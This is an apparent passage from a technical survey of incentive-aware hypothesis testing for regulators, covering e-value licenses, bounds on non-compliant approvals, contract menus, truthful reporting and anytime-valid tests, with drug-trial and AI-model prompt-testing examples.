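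Bates and colleagues argue that the caps need not limit what good providers earn, because e-values grow exponentially with the amount of data. In the prompt test, the sliding license doubles about every 77 clean answers and soon exceeds the value of most markets. That may make caps more acceptable to providers, but not easier to enforce. Enforcement is simpler when the party that sets the test also hands out the reward. Chugg and colleagues give the example of an online platform that decides how much traffic to send to each advertisement or app. For drugs, *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) lets the regulator decide how widely a company may market a treatment, which is easier to observe than profit.

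Every license is a multiple of C, so an error in C affects the whole menu. If the regulator puts the cost at $1 million but the provider can run the test for $400,000, a model at 1% brings an expected profit of $600,000. A regulator that underestimates the cost shrinks every license and may lose some compliant providers, but it doesn't attract non-compliant ones. If it bases the licenses on what providers say they spent, they have a reason to overstate it. A high cost also leads to a weak test, as it does under Tetenov's rule.

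Finally, the data have to be reported honestly. Hiding one harmful answer in an otherwise clean run is worth $13.6 million to a provider with the sliding license and $20.4 million to one with the clean-run license. Ramdas assumes an experiment that the regulator can verify and writes that strategic manipulation of data is "arguably impossible to handle". Chugg and colleagues leave open whether the data are collected by the provider alone, by the provider under supervision, or by a trusted third party. Because a provider can gain this much by hiding a single answer, a regulator would be unwise to let it collect the data alone.

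## What a provider believes, fears and reports, 2023 to 2026

An incentive-aligned contract can still attract a company that thinks its own model has only a 30% chance of being compliant. The regulator can't observe this estimate, and asking for it doesn't help, because the company would name a higher figure if that led to an easier test.

### What the decision to enter reveals

In 2023 Bates, Jordan and their co-authors pointed out that the company's decision to enter already gives part of the answer. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* turns this into a limit on the share of approved products that are non-compliant:

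1. A provider enters only if its expected profit is at least zero, so it must expect to pass with a probability of at least C/R.
2. A non-compliant product passes with a probability of at most α. Whatever the provider believes, the probability that its product is non-compliant and also passes is therefore no more than α.
3. Dividing the second figure by the first shows that non-compliant products receive at most αR/C of approvals.

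Suppose α is 0.5%, a trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion, so C/R is 5%. If companies run 1,000 such trials, they must expect at least 50 approvals to break even, and on average no more than five can go to ineffective drugs. So at most 10% of approved drugs are ineffective.

α alone can't give such a figure without a count of the good and bad products that come forward. The bound needs no such count, because the fee limits who enters.

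A regulator can also choose an acceptable non-compliant share first and calculate α from it. In the prompt test with C/R at 1%, keeping that share below 10% requires an α of 0.1%, or 688 clean answers, and a model that gives bad answers to 0.1% of prompts passes half the time. Accepting a share of 25% requires 597 clean answers, and the same model passes 55% of the time. Bates and his co-authors favour about 25% for drugs because they think rejecting good drugs does a lot of harm.

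For the FDA's two-trial standard, with a trial cost of $50 million, they calculated a bound of 1.25% for a drug worth $1 billion and 12.5% for one worth $10 billion. They concluded that the standard was too strict for typical drugs. The FDA's 2026 default of one trial loosens the standard, as they wanted, but perhaps too much for cheap trials. If a single trial at the two-sided 5% level were the only safeguard, the bound for a $1 billion drug would be 17% with a $150 million trial and 83% with a $30 million one.

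An example in the same paper shows what happens when α reaches C/R. One provider in a hundred has a product with an 80% chance of working, and the other 99 know that theirs don't work. The trial costs 1 and approval is worth 100. With α just below 1%, only the promising providers enter, and about 2.6% of approved products are ineffective. At 1% the others enter too, and the ineffective share jumps to about 93%. The bound is close to the truth at 1% but much too pessimistic just below it.

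Providers can also be wrong about their own products. A second theorem covers this case because it applies to a group of entrants whatever they believe. If n providers break even on average, they receive at least nC/R approvals on average, and no more than nα of those go to non-compliant products. So if the non-compliant share of expected approvals is above αR/C, the group as a whole must be losing money. Bates and his co-authors argue that drug companies can't be systematically losing money on trials, because they stay in business. This is plausible for an established industry that lives on sales of approved drugs, but less convincing for a young industry whose investors cover its losses for years.

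### How confident an entrant must be

The second step of the derivation overestimates the chance that a provider has a non-compliant product and passes. That chance reaches α only if the provider is certain that its product is non-compliant, and such a provider would stay out when α is below C/R. Shi, Bates and Wainwright remove this overestimate in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*.

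Let q be the probability that the provider gives to its product being non-compliant, and β the power of the test. The provider expects to pass with probability qα + (1 − q)β. It enters only if this is at least C/R, which means

q ≤ (β − C/R)/(β − α).

The non-compliant share of approvals is largest when q is at this limit. It then equals q times the old bound, so the new bound is

(αR/C) × (β − C/R)/(β − α).

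In the example of the $1 billion drug, suppose an effective drug passes 80% of the time. A company can be 94% sure that its drug is useless and still run the trial, so the bound falls only from 10% to 9.4%. If an effective drug passed only 10% of the time, the company would run the trial only if it believed its drug had at least a 47% chance of working, and the bound would fall to 5.3%. Running the trial is a stronger sign of confidence when the test is weak, but a weak test also rejects most of the good products.

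The word "sharp" in the title means that nobody can lower the bound without knowing more about the providers. A provider whose q is at the limit meets the bound exactly. Shi, Bates and Wainwright also prove that a mixed population can come as close to the bound as desired at any chosen list of significance levels. In the population they construct, a slightly less confident kind of provider begins to enter at each of those levels and makes up nearly all the entrants. In their example with twenty kinds, the share was within 0.2 percentage points of the bound at those levels. Real populations are unlikely to be arranged this way, so the true share will usually be lower.

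### Fear of losing the fee

These calculations treat a dollar lost as equal to a dollar gained. A small company that could go bankrupt after a failed test will be more cautious. Economists describe this with a utility function, U, which measures how much the provider values each level of wealth. U is concave if each extra dollar is worth no more than the one before, and a provider is risk-averse if its U is both concave and curved.

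The 2024 theorem applies to any concave utility function that never falls as wealth rises. If the provider starts with wealth W, the theorem uses three differences in utility:

- L is what the provider loses by failing instead of staying out, U(W) − U(W − C).
- G₁ is what it gains on average by passing instead of failing when its product is compliant.
- G₀ is the same gain when its product is non-compliant.

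If α is below L/G₀, the non-compliant share of approvals is at most

α(βG₁ − L) / [(β − α)L + αβ(G₁ − G₀)].

Here α is the average chance of passing for the provider's possible non-compliant products, and β is the average for its possible compliant ones. The theorem also assumes that the average reward covers the cost, that compliant products tend to earn at least as much as non-compliant ones, and that luck in the test has no effect on luck in the market.

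If both kinds of product earn the same (G₁ = G₀), the formula becomes the earlier one with L/G₁ in place of C/R. L/G₁ is the lowest chance of passing at which the provider will enter.

Suppose the fee is $1 million, the reward is $100 million, and utility is the square root of wealth. A provider with $1 billion enters if its chance of passing is at least 1.02%, close to the 1% given by C/R. A provider with $4 million needs a chance of at least 3.2%. If the test requires 400 clean answers, a model that gives a bad answer 1% of the time has a 1.8% chance of passing, so only the richer provider would submit it. The poorer provider's caution also keeps out good products. If the test requires 1,000 clean answers, a compliant model that gives a bad answer 0.4% of the time also has a 1.8% chance of passing, and again only the richer provider would submit it.

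A risk-averse provider also values an uncertain reward below its average. In simulations by Shi, Bates and Wainwright, the bound fell as rewards became more variable, so a regulator could loosen the test without accepting a larger non-compliant share. But the regulator has to judge the providers' caution correctly. If it mistakes very cautious providers for risk-neutral ones, it may set α so low that none of them enters. If it overestimates their caution, it lets in products it meant to keep out.

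The theorem doesn't cover risk-seeking providers, because their utility isn't concave. By the same comparison, if the provider with $4 million valued the square of its wealth, it would pay the fee for a 0.07% chance of passing. Even the 688-prompt test would not deter it from submitting a model at 1%. A company close to bankruptcy may act this way because it has little left to lose. The 2024 paper cites evidence that most companies are risk-averse, but a regulator can't assume that every entrant is.

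Shi, Bates and Wainwright applied their bounds to drugs. They assumed that a trial costs $200 million and the company has $5 billion. They also assumed that an ineffective drug would earn $800 million if approved, and an effective one between $1 billion and $50 billion. The table gives some of their results.

| Chance that an ineffective drug passes | Value of an effective drug | Old bound, αR/C | New bound, risk-neutral | Slightly risk-averse | Highly risk-averse |
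|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0625% | $25 billion | 7.8% | 7.2% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| 0.5% | $1 billion | 2.5% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 0.5% | $25 billion | 62.5% | 38.8% | 29.9% | 22.9% |
| 5% | $1 billion | 25% | 20% | 19.4% | 18.8% |
| 5% | $25 billion | none | 88.6% | 83.9% | 78.3% |

The bound falls from 62.5% to 38.8% mostly because the new one drops the assumption that an ineffective drug earns as much as an effective one. With that assumption, the new bound would be 62.3%, so the sharper mathematics alone lowers it by only 0.2 percentage points.

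With these rewards, a risk-neutral company that knew its drug was useless would need a 25% chance of passing to justify a trial, so it would stay out in every row. The bad approvals come from companies that think their drug might work. When an effective drug is worth $25 billion and is sure to pass, a risk-neutral company would run the 0.5% trial even if it gave its drug only a 0.8% chance of working. In Tetenov's counterexample, a product that was probably harmful was still worth testing for the same reason.

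The share of non-compliant products a regulator can accept among those it approves depends on the benefit B of approving a compliant product and the harm H of approving a non-compliant one. The 2024 paper proves that a test never does net harm on average, whatever the providers believe, exactly when the sharp bound on this share is at most B/(B + H). This limit is 50% if the harm equals the benefit and 25% if the harm is three times the benefit. Because the limit is below 100%, the regulator usually needs a stricter test than one at level C/R, which Tetenov derived for providers who know their products exactly.

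### A menu that sorts providers by confidence

A single test is too strict for providers with good reason to be confident and too loose for those with reason to doubt. In *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, published in 2025, the same three researchers let providers choose from a menu of contracts, each combining a significance level, a reward and a fee. The menu is "separating" if every provider does best by choosing the contract meant for its q.

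A small version with the prompt test shows how this works. Suppose every model is either at 1% or at 0.1%. Confident providers give their models an 80% chance of being compliant, doubtful ones give theirs 20%, and both are right on average. The regulator wants at most 10% of approvals in each group to be non-compliant. For the confident group, 100 clean answers are enough (9.2%), but the doubtful group needs about 400 (9.7%). If the terms were otherwise equal, everyone would choose the shorter test. The regulator therefore attaches different rewards and fees:

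| Contract | Reward | Fee | Expected profit, confident provider | Expected profit, doubtful provider | Expected profit, provider sure of non-compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 clean answers | $150 million | $70 million | $49.6 million | $1.1 million | −$15.1 million |
| 400 clean answers | $100 million | $10 million | $44.0 million | $4.8 million | −$8.2 million |

Confident providers choose the short test, doubtful ones choose the long test, and a provider that knows its model is non-compliant takes neither. If every provider took the long test, a compliant model from a confident provider would pass 67% of the time instead of 90%.

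A contract's expected profit is R × [(1 − q)β + qα] − C, which falls in a straight line as q rises. The line is steeper for the short test, because that contract offers more to a provider with a compliant model and takes a larger fee from one that fails. The two lines cross at q = 56%, and every provider with a lower q prefers the short test.

With many levels of confidence, the regulator needs one line for each q, and each line must be the highest at its own q. The tops of these lines then form a convex curve, one that falls steeply at first and flattens out. The central theorem of the 2025 paper is that every separating menu comes from such a curve and that every such curve gives a separating menu, as long as it doesn't drop below zero for anyone the regulator wants to admit. The height of the curve at q is the provider's expected profit. The regulator calculates each contract in two steps:

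1. It divides the steepness of the curve at q by β − α to get the reward.
2. It multiplies the reward by that provider's expected chance of passing, then subtracts the height of the curve to get the fee.

The regulator doesn't need to know how many providers of each kind exist, but it does need to know the power of the test.

The method is related to proper scoring rules, which are ways of paying forecasters so that they expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe. For example, a forecaster could receive 1 minus the squared error of a rain forecast. Someone who believes there is a 70% chance of rain expects 0.79 from reporting 70%, and only 0.70 from reporting 100%. A rule is strictly proper if any report other than the true belief lowers the expected payment. A separating menu gives providers the same incentive, but the regulator has less control over it because the regulator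 never learns for certain whether a product is compliant and can pay only according to the test result.

Making providers reveal their beliefs usually costs something, because the better ones have to earn more from their own contract than from imitating the others. The 2025 paper compares this with offering everyone the contract meant for the least confident entrant, and shows that the regulator can make the extra cost as small as it likes by making the curve almost straight. The contracts are then worth nearly the same to each provider, so a provider loses very little by choosing the wrong one, and a small miscalculation could lead it to do so.

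A separating menu may be impossible if the market sets the reward. Suppose both contracts in the example offered $100 million. The short test would raise a confident provider's chance of passing by 26 percentage points and a doubtful provider's by 33. The doubtful provider would therefore pay any extra fee that the confident one would pay for the short test. With a fixed reward, the method works only when α is strict enough that loosening it by one percentage point raises the power by more than one point. In one simulation with a strong effect, the loosest such α was about 16%. For drugs, the 2025 paper suggests that the FDA could vary the cost instead, for instance by requiring a down payment.

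The paper relies on proofs and on simulations with normally distributed data, and has no data from real providers. In one simulation, the regulator accepts a non-compliant share of 25%, and providers' values of q range from 30% to 70%. The most confident providers then receive a test with a 74% significance level, so nearly three in four of their ineffective products pass, while the most doubtful providers receive a test with a 2% level.

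A test that loose protects the public only if the provider's confidence is justified. Suppose half of the confident providers' models in the prompt example are non-compliant, instead of one in five. About 29% of their approved models would then be non-compliant, but these providers would still make an average profit of $25 million each, so losses would not drive the overconfident ones out of the market.

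The regulator can also be wrong about the test's power. In simulations, the non-compliant share could far exceed its limit if effective products worked less well than the regulator had assumed, but it hardly exceeded the limit if they worked better. Shi, Wainwright and Bates therefore advise designing the menu for the weakest plausible effect.

### Why providers exaggerate

A regulator or buyer may also want to know how good a product is. Suppose the regulator offers the sliding license from the prompt test but lets the provider set the rival harm rate, previously fixed at 0.1%, by claiming a rate for its own model. With an entry cost of $1 million, a provider whose model has a harm rate of 0.1% expects $11.5 million from an honest claim and $15.1 million from claiming that its model never gives a harmful answer. Every compliant provider does best by claiming zero, so the regulator can't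 use the claims to tell compliant models apart.

Ramdas shows that likelihood-ratio rewards have the same fault when the data are normally distributed. Let the experiment produce one measurement, x, with a true mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ. The product is worthless if μ is zero or less. The provider reports a mean m before the experiment and then receives

C × exp(mx/σ² − m²/2σ²).

This is a valid license if σ is known, because its average is at most C for every worthless product. For a good product the average is C × exp(mμ/σ²), which keeps rising as m rises. If μ and σ are both 1, the average is 2.7 times the cost for an honest report of 1, 7.4 times for a report of 2, and 148 times for a report of 5.

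With the last of these, the provider would recover its cost only 6.7% of the time, compared with 69% for an honest report. A provider that maximised the average logarithm of the payout would report μ truthfully, so a suitable aversion to risk could remove the motive to exaggerate. Ramdas analyses only providers that maximise the average payout.

A provider with a worthless product can benefit from understating the noise, but not from exaggerating the mean as long as the license uses the correct σ. Suppose μ is 0 and σ is 2, but the provider reports a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The license then pays C × exp(x − ½). The average of exp(x) is exp(μ + σ²/2), or exp(2), so the average payout is C × exp(1.5), about 4.5 times the cost. If the cost is $1 million, the provider expects a profit of about $3.5 million from a product that does nothing. Even if μ were −1, meaning the product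 did harm, the provider would expect a payout of about 1.65 times the cost.

When a provider underreports the noise, large results look like strong evidence even though they are common. Preventing this requires each license to be unprofitable for worthless products under every possible σ, including values that contradict the provider's report.

### Contracts that reward the truth

Ramdas constructs licenses that meet this condition and make the true report the provider's only best choice. Each license must give every good product an expected profit and must be admissible, meaning that no other valid license pays at least as much for every result and more for some.

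One solution suits a provider that knows its product's mean effect but not the noise. It receives

C × {1 + η[K(x − m) − K(x)]}, where K(d) = exp(−d²/2a).

The regulator chooses η between 0 and 1 and a positive number a. K is largest when d is zero, so the provider earns a bonus if the result is close to its claim and pays a penalty if the result is close to zero. The average bonus is largest when m equals μ, whatever the noise. If μ is zero or negative, any positive claim is further from μ than zero is, so the average penalty is larger than the average bonus.

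When C is $1 million, a = 1 and η = 0.9, the provider of a good product with μ and σ both equal to 1 has an expected profit of about $141,000 if it makes an honest claim, $102,000 if it claims 0.5, and nothing if it claims 2. The provider of the worthless product with a standard deviation of 2 now loses about $38,000 on average if it claims an effect of 1.

The payout under this license is always less than twice the cost, which would be a poor reward for strong evidence from a large trial. Ramdas therefore combines it with a second component that grows with the evidence. One version counts the positive measurements. If all twenty of twenty are positive, this component is about 100,000 times the cost, before the regulator applies its chosen weight. The component is the same for every claim, so the honest claim remains the best.

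The same approach works for other symmetric distributions with a single peak, even if nobody knows their exact shape. If a provider knows both the mean and the noise, a separate menu built from three summaries of the measurement gives it a reason to report both honestly.

### When one measurement is not enough

Honest reporting is harder to reward without assumptions about the shape of the distribution. Suppose measurements can't be negative and the requirement is a mean above 1. Ramdas proves that every admissible license based on one measurement x pays C × [1 + λ(x − 1)], for some λ between 0 and 1. A provider with mean μ therefore receives C × [1 + λ(μ − 1)] on average. Every compliant provider wants the largest λ, so the regulator can't tell from the choice of license whether a provider's mean is 1.5 or 5. Inadmissible licenses based on one measurement can reward honesty, but they pay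 less than the regulator could safely offer.

Two independent measurements, x and y, are enough. Their average is μ on average, and their product is μ² on average, so a license can combine two different facts about the mean. Ramdas uses

C × {1 + η[(x + y)/2 − 1 + (m + 1)(xy − 1)] / √(1 + (m + 1)²)},

with η below about 0.71. A compliant provider's expected payout is highest when m equals μ, regardless of every other feature of the distribution.

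But the advantage of honesty can be very small. With η = 0.7 and a cost of $1 million, a provider with a true mean of 2 expects about $3.21 million from an honest claim. Claiming 5 instead lowers that by only about $27,000. A company that also wanted to impress investors with its claim could easily have a stronger motive to exaggerate.

The result also requires a known lower limit on the measurements. If losses can be arbitrarily large, a product that looks good in almost every test may still have a tiny chance of a loss so great that its mean falls below the requirement. Ramdas proves that no valid license can then guarantee an expected profit, even for a good product, with any fixed number of measurements. For harms that are rare but almost unlimited, a regulator would need some reason beyond the measurements to believe that the harm has a limit before it could use these contracts.

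Ramdas acknowledges using GPT extensively to develop the initial ideas. The paper's results are theoretical, and it doesn't test the contracts on real providers. It leaves finding the best truthful contract to future work, along with handling providers that don't simply maximise their average payout. It also leaves open what happens when a provider chooses both its claim and when to stop collecting data. The best claim for a fixed-length experiment may not be the best for one that the provider can end early.

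## Letting the provider choose the size of the study, 2025

A drug company usually decides for itself how many patients to enroll, and its choice affects both the cost of the trial and the chance of passing. Tetenov's rule takes that number as given. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, by Safwan Hossain, Yatong Chen and Yiling Chen, lets the provider choose it before seeing any data. Most earlier work limits only wrong approvals, but the regulator in this paper also aims to limit the number of good products that fail the test or never enter it.

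Each patient either recovers or doesn't. A product's true success rate is μ, which only the provider knows. The baseline, μ_b, is the rate that existing treatments achieve, and a product below it is non-compliant. The regulator knows how success rates are distributed among products in general. It also knows R and the provider's costs. The steps are:

1. The regulator announces α.
2. The provider stays out, or chooses a number of patients, n, within permitted limits. It pays a fixed cost c₀ plus c for each patient.
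3. The regulator calculates the p-value for a product at the baseline, and approves if it is α or lower.

With the usual normal approximation, the probability of passing is

Pass(α, μ, n) = 1 − Φ([zσ_b − √n(μ − μ_b)] / σ).

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and z is the value it exceeds with probability α (1.645 for 5%). The noise per patient is σ = √(μ(1 − μ)) for the product and σ_b, calculated in the same way, for the baseline. The provider's expected profit is

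R × Pass(α, μ, n) − c₀ − cn.

### Why a weak product wants a small study

In the first formula, √n multiplies μ − μ_b, so adding patients raises the chance of passing for a product above the baseline and lowers it for one below. A product at the baseline passes with probability α, whatever the size of the study. A provider whose product is below the baseline has two reasons to buy the smallest study allowed: it costs less, and the product is more likely to pass by chance.

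Suppose the baseline is 50%, α is 5% and approval is worth $1 billion. A study costs $10 million plus $100,000 per patient, and the provider can enroll 100 patients ($20 million in all) or 400 ($50 million).

| True success rate | Passes with 100 patients | Passes with 400 patients | Expected profit, 100 patients | Expected profit, 400 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 1.2% | 0.2% | −$8 million | −$48 million |
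| 49% | 3.3% | 2.0% | $13 million | −$30 million |
| 50% | 5.0% | 5.0% | $30 million | $0 |
| 51% | 7.4% | 10.7% | $54 million | $57 million |
| 55% | 26% | 64% | $238 million | $589 million |

With 100 patients, about 58.2% must recover for the product to pass, and with 400 only about 54.1%. The product at 49% is still less likely to pass the larger study, because results there vary half as much. Its result must exceed its own average by 2.05 standard deviations, compared with 1.84 in the smaller study.

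The provider of the 55% product is willing to pay for the larger study. If it could choose any number of patients from 100 upwards, it would enroll about 1,230. A 60% product needs only about 410, and an 80% product needs only 100 because it is so clearly better than the baseline. The regulator therefore can't judge a product by the size of its study, since the worst and best products both have the smallest studies.

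### Who enters

For any given study, a better product is more likely to pass. So if one provider expects a profit from entering, every provider with a better product does too, since it could run the same study. This gives a participation threshold, the lowest success rate at which a provider enters. The threshold falls as α rises, because an easier test makes entry worthwhile for weaker products.

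At one value of α, the threshold is exactly at the baseline. Hossain, Chen and Chen call this the critical level, α̂, and find it by repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie. A formula also follows from their model. A baseline product passes with probability α in a study of any size, so its provider buys the smallest, with m patients, and breaks even when

α̂ = (c₀ + cm) / R.

This is Tetenov's C/R, where C is now the cost of the smallest permitted study. In the example, C/R is $20 million divided by $1 billion, or 2%.

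Below α̂, no non-compliant provider enters, so the rate of wrong approvals is zero. Raising α towards α̂ brings in more good products without causing any wrong approvals. Above α̂, wrong approvals rise with α while the share of good products that the regulator misses keeps falling. The best α is therefore never below α̂, whatever the distribution of quality and however the two kinds of error are weighted.

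It isn't obvious that an easier test always helps good products, because their providers may respond by enrolling fewer patients. If α rises from 5% to 10%, the provider of the 55% product cuts its study from about 1,230 patients to about 1,020. Its chance of passing still edges up, from 96.9% to 97.2%, and the paper proves that the chance never falls. (One lemma in the appendix claims that each extra patient always adds less than the one before. That is false for very strict tests, but the proof needs it only at the size the provider chooses.)

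### Finding the best level

The regulator minimises a weighted sum of the average chance that a non-compliant product gets approved and the average chance that a compliant one doesn't. Each average covers only its own group, so the weights have to reflect how common non-compliant products are as well as how much harm they do. There is no formula for the best α, so the regulator calculates α̂ and then compares the sum at that level and higher ones, using what it knows about the distribution of quality.

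For example, suppose every non-compliant product is at 49%, while half the compliant ones are at 51% and half at 55%. Providers choose between the same two study sizes as before.

| α | Participation threshold | Non-compliant products approved | Compliant products not approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51.4% | 0% | 81% |
| 2% (α̂) | 50.0% | 0% | 74% |
| 3.1% | 49.1% | 0% | 70% |
| 5% | 48.0% | 3.3% | 63% |
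| 10% | 46.2% | 6.9% | 52% |

Because this regulator knows that no product lies between 49% and 50%, it can raise the level to almost 3.2% before the first non-compliant provider enters. It should stop there if it gives wrong approvals three times the weight of missed good products. With equal weights, the best level is about 25%. So α̂ is a firm lower limit, but how far above it to set the level depends heavily on a judgment about harm.

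A regulator that watches only the products it tests can easily misjudge the effect of loosening the test. At 1%, the 51% products stay out, and 31% of all good products enter and fail. At 2%, the 51% products enter and nearly all fail, so the share of good products that enter and fail rises to 74%, even though more good products now reach the market. Hossain, Chen and Chen found the same effect in simulations with a baseline of 50%. Loosening the test increased the failures a regulator would see when most products were only slightly better than the baseline, and reduced them when most were much better.

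### The comparison with drug markets

The paper compares α̂ with the customary 5% level for three kinds of drug, using costs and revenues from published studies, a US government estimate and industry websites. The last column of the table shows the lowest fixed cost divided by the highest revenue, and the highest fixed cost divided by the lowest revenue.

| Category | Fixed cost: median (range) | Cost per patient | Revenue if approved | Fixed cost as a share of revenue |
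|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer drugs | $648 million ($150 million–$1 billion) | $136,000 | $1.5–50 billion | 0.3%–67% |
| Cardiovascular drugs | $141 million ($74–183 million) | $128,000 | $1–10 billion, median $3.56 billion | 0.7%–18% |
| Vaccines | $886 million ($100 million–$1 billion) | $50,000 | $6.9–36.9 billion | 0.3%–14% |

Hossain, Chen and Chen conclude that 5% is ideal at around the median revenue in each category and that their model roughly captures the economics of drug approval. The arithmetic works for cardiovascular drugs, where the smallest study has 300 patients and costs about $179 million, or 5.0% of the median revenue.

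The claim has weaker support for the other two categories. The cancer figures come from a study of ten drugs whose median revenue, according to a summary on cancer.fr, was $1.66 billion over a median of four years on the market. The fixed cost is 39% of that. It would be 5% if revenue were about $13 billion, but the evidence that a cancer drug earns $10–15 billion over its lifetime is rougher. The paper lists no median revenue for vaccines.

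Data on cancer drugs provide some independent support. Tay-Teo, Ilbawi and Hill (2019), in *Comparison of Sales Income and Research and Development Costs*, found that 99 approved drugs had earned a median of $14.50 in sales income for every dollar of research and development. The median ratio of research and development costs to sales income was therefore 6.9%, though it ranged from 1.8% to 30% for individual drugs.

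Even so, the fit is weak evidence for the model. The ranges in the table are so wide that 1% or 10% would also have fallen within all three. Some of the inputs are also doubtful. The vaccine cost is an average, not a median, in the original estimate by ASPE, a research office of the US health department. *An explainable machine learning-based phenomapping strategy for adaptive predictive enrichment*, a paper on trial design, cites a median cost of $41,413 per patient in pivotal trials, about a third of the figures used for cancer and cardiovascular drugs. Fixed costs dominate, which limits the effect of these errors.

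A larger problem is that the fixed cost includes money the company has already spent. The $648 million is the cost of developing a cancer drug from the start, and much of it is gone by the time the company plans its final trial, when only the remaining cost affects the decision. If the remaining cost were $50 million and the drug could earn $13 billion, α̂ would be 0.4%. The paper also uses revenue where the model needs profit, which has the opposite effect of making α̂ too low.

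The 5% is also the wrong number to compare with α. In the model, α is the chance that a product no better than the baseline gets approved, and under the FDA's default standards, old and new, that chance is at most 2.5%. The 5% that α agrees with is the customary threshold for one p-value.

No regulator varied α to see how companies responded. Hossain, Chen and Chen suggest that companies set prices and study sizes to be profitable under the existing rule. In that case revenues would tend to match the 5% level even if it were a poor choice for the public. The comparison also gives no information about the distribution of quality, since α̂ doesn't depend on it, and the distributions in the simulations are invented. A better test would look at what happens after a rule changes, such as the FDA's move to one trial in 2026. The model predicts that companies will then seek approval for weaker products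 and products with smaller markets.

The paper nevertheless draws policy advice from the comparison. It puts α̂ between 10% and 20% for a cancer drug with revenue of $5 billion, and argues that a 5% test keeps out effective drugs with modest sales. It also considers the objection that a looser test would make it worth submitting an ineffective drug that could earn $25 billion, and replies that the market and later monitoring would expose such a drug before it earned that much. This is plausible, but it means R is lower for non-compliant products than for compliant ones, whereas the model uses the same R for both.

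### Minimum sizes and small markets

A firmer lesson is that a regulator who fixes α but lets the provider choose any number of patients offers a cheap gamble to providers with bad products. If the minimum in the first example were 400 patients, α̂ would rise from 2% to 5%, and the provider of the 49% product would expect to lose $30 million instead of making $13 million. The provider of the 55% product would be unaffected, since it wanted at least 400 patients anyway.

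The prompt test needs at least 299 prompts. With a $1 million fee and a $100 million reward, providers could profit from entering models with harm rates of up to about 1.5%. If the regulator required at least 1,000 prompts for the same fee, the provider would choose 1,049, the smallest size at which the 5% level allows five harmful answers, and the limit for profitable entry would fall to about 1.2%. A larger test thus keeps out models that are clearly too harmful, but a model with a harm rate of exactly 1% would still pass about 5% of the time.

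Extra patients cost far more than extra prompts, so a high minimum study size is a greater obstacle for drugs, especially those with small markets, such as treatments for rare diseases. If approval were worth $50 million, a 400-patient study would cost that entire amount, and no provider would seek approval, however good its product. With a minimum of 100 patients, a provider would seek approval if its product had a success rate of at least about 57%. Hossain, Chen and Chen suggest selectively loosening α or subsidising trials.

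A subsidy can also make the gamble cheaper for non-compliant providers, unless it depends on approval. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments*, study a regulator that refunds part of the provider's costs only if the product is approved. Suppose the regulator in the $50 million market requires 400 patients, keeps α at 5% and promises a full refund on approval. A product at 60% passes 99% of the time, so its provider now expects a profit of about $49 million instead of a small loss. The provider of a baseline product still expects to lose $45 million, because it probably won't get the refund.

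Artola Velasco and colleagues simulated their scheme using data about antibiotics and found that it raised the benefit to society by more than 35% compared with standard trials. The subsidy accounts for only part of that gain, because the scheme also splits the trial into stages and lets the provider stop after any stage.

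## Tests that may be watched and stopped at any time, 2022 to 2026

A provider that chooses when to stop an ordinary 5% test can more than double its chance of getting a non-compliant model approved. A regulator can remove this advantage by replacing the p-value with a test martingale, a running e-value that the regulator updates after every answer. If the model is non-compliant, the average e-value when the test stops cannot exceed 1, however the provider chooses when to stop.

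### A gambler's capital

Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets before each answer that it will be harmless. Let h be 1 for a harmless answer and 0 for a harmful one, and let τ (tau) be 0.99, the share of harmless answers that a compliant model must exceed. Each answer multiplies the gambler's capital by

1 + λ(h − τ).

The number λ (lambda) is the size of the bet. It must lie between 0 and 1/τ, and the gambler must choose it before seeing the answer. Ramdas and Wang show that the multiplier is an e-value for any h between 0 and 1 whose true average is at most τ, so it also works when a judge grades answers on a scale.

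The formula describes a bet in which the gambler stakes a share λτ of the capital and keeps the rest. Each dollar staked returns 1/0.99 dollars, or about $1.01, if the answer is harmless, and nothing if it is harmful. A stake of 90% (λ = 0.909) multiplies the capital by about 1.009 after a harmless answer and by 0.1 after a harmful one, the same as the sliding license.

For a non-compliant model, this game is at best fair. The proof that stopping doesn't help has three steps:

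1. Suppose the score is now M. Under the null hypothesis, the next h averages at most τ whatever the earlier answers were, and λ is already fixed. So the next score averages at most M.
2. The provider decides whether to continue by looking at the answers so far. If it stops, the score stays at M. If it continues, the next score averages at most M. Neither choice raises the average.
3. The score starts at 1, so by repeating this argument, its average when the provider stops is at most 1. This holds for any fixed maximum number of prompts. Because the score is never negative, it also holds when there is no maximum.

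Step 3 would fail if the gambler could borrow. Someone who starts with a $1 stake and doubles it after every loss in a fair coin game is sure to finish $1 ahead eventually, but may owe an enormous sum before then.

Ville's inequality (1939) follows directly. If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the score ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To see why, suppose the provider stops as soon as the score reaches 1/α. If the probability of this were above α, those cases alone would push the average score above 1. Markov's inequality gives the same limit, but only for the score at one chosen moment.

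### What 50 extra prompts buy

For approval at the 1% level, the score must reach 100. With a 90% stake, that takes 509 clean answers in a row from the start, compared with 459 for a fixed test at the same level. The provider doesn't have to announce the number of answers in advance, and it can watch the score throughout.

The 50 extra prompts are needed because the gambler holds back 10% of the capital, not because the test can be stopped at any time. A gambler who stakes everything on each answer (λ = 1/0.99) may also stop at any time, and reaches 100 after 459 clean answers, the same number as in the fixed test. But the first harmful answer leaves that gambler with nothing. Holding back 10% slows the capital's growth but lets it recover from a harmful answer.

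| Harmful answers allowed | Fixed test at 1%: prompts | Model at 0.1% passes | Running score: prompts to reach 100 | Model at 0.1% has passed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 459 | 63% | 509 | 60% |
| 1 | 662 | 86% | 765 | 84% |
| 2 | 838 | 95% | 1,020 | 93% |

A regulator that uses the fixed test must choose one row before the test begins. If the provider could try the three fixed rules in turn on one growing run, a model at 1% would pass about 2% of the time. With the running score, the provider can go through all three rows and keep testing, and a model at 1% still has just under a 1% chance of ever passing. A model at 0.1% is certain to pass eventually, after about 684 prompts on average.

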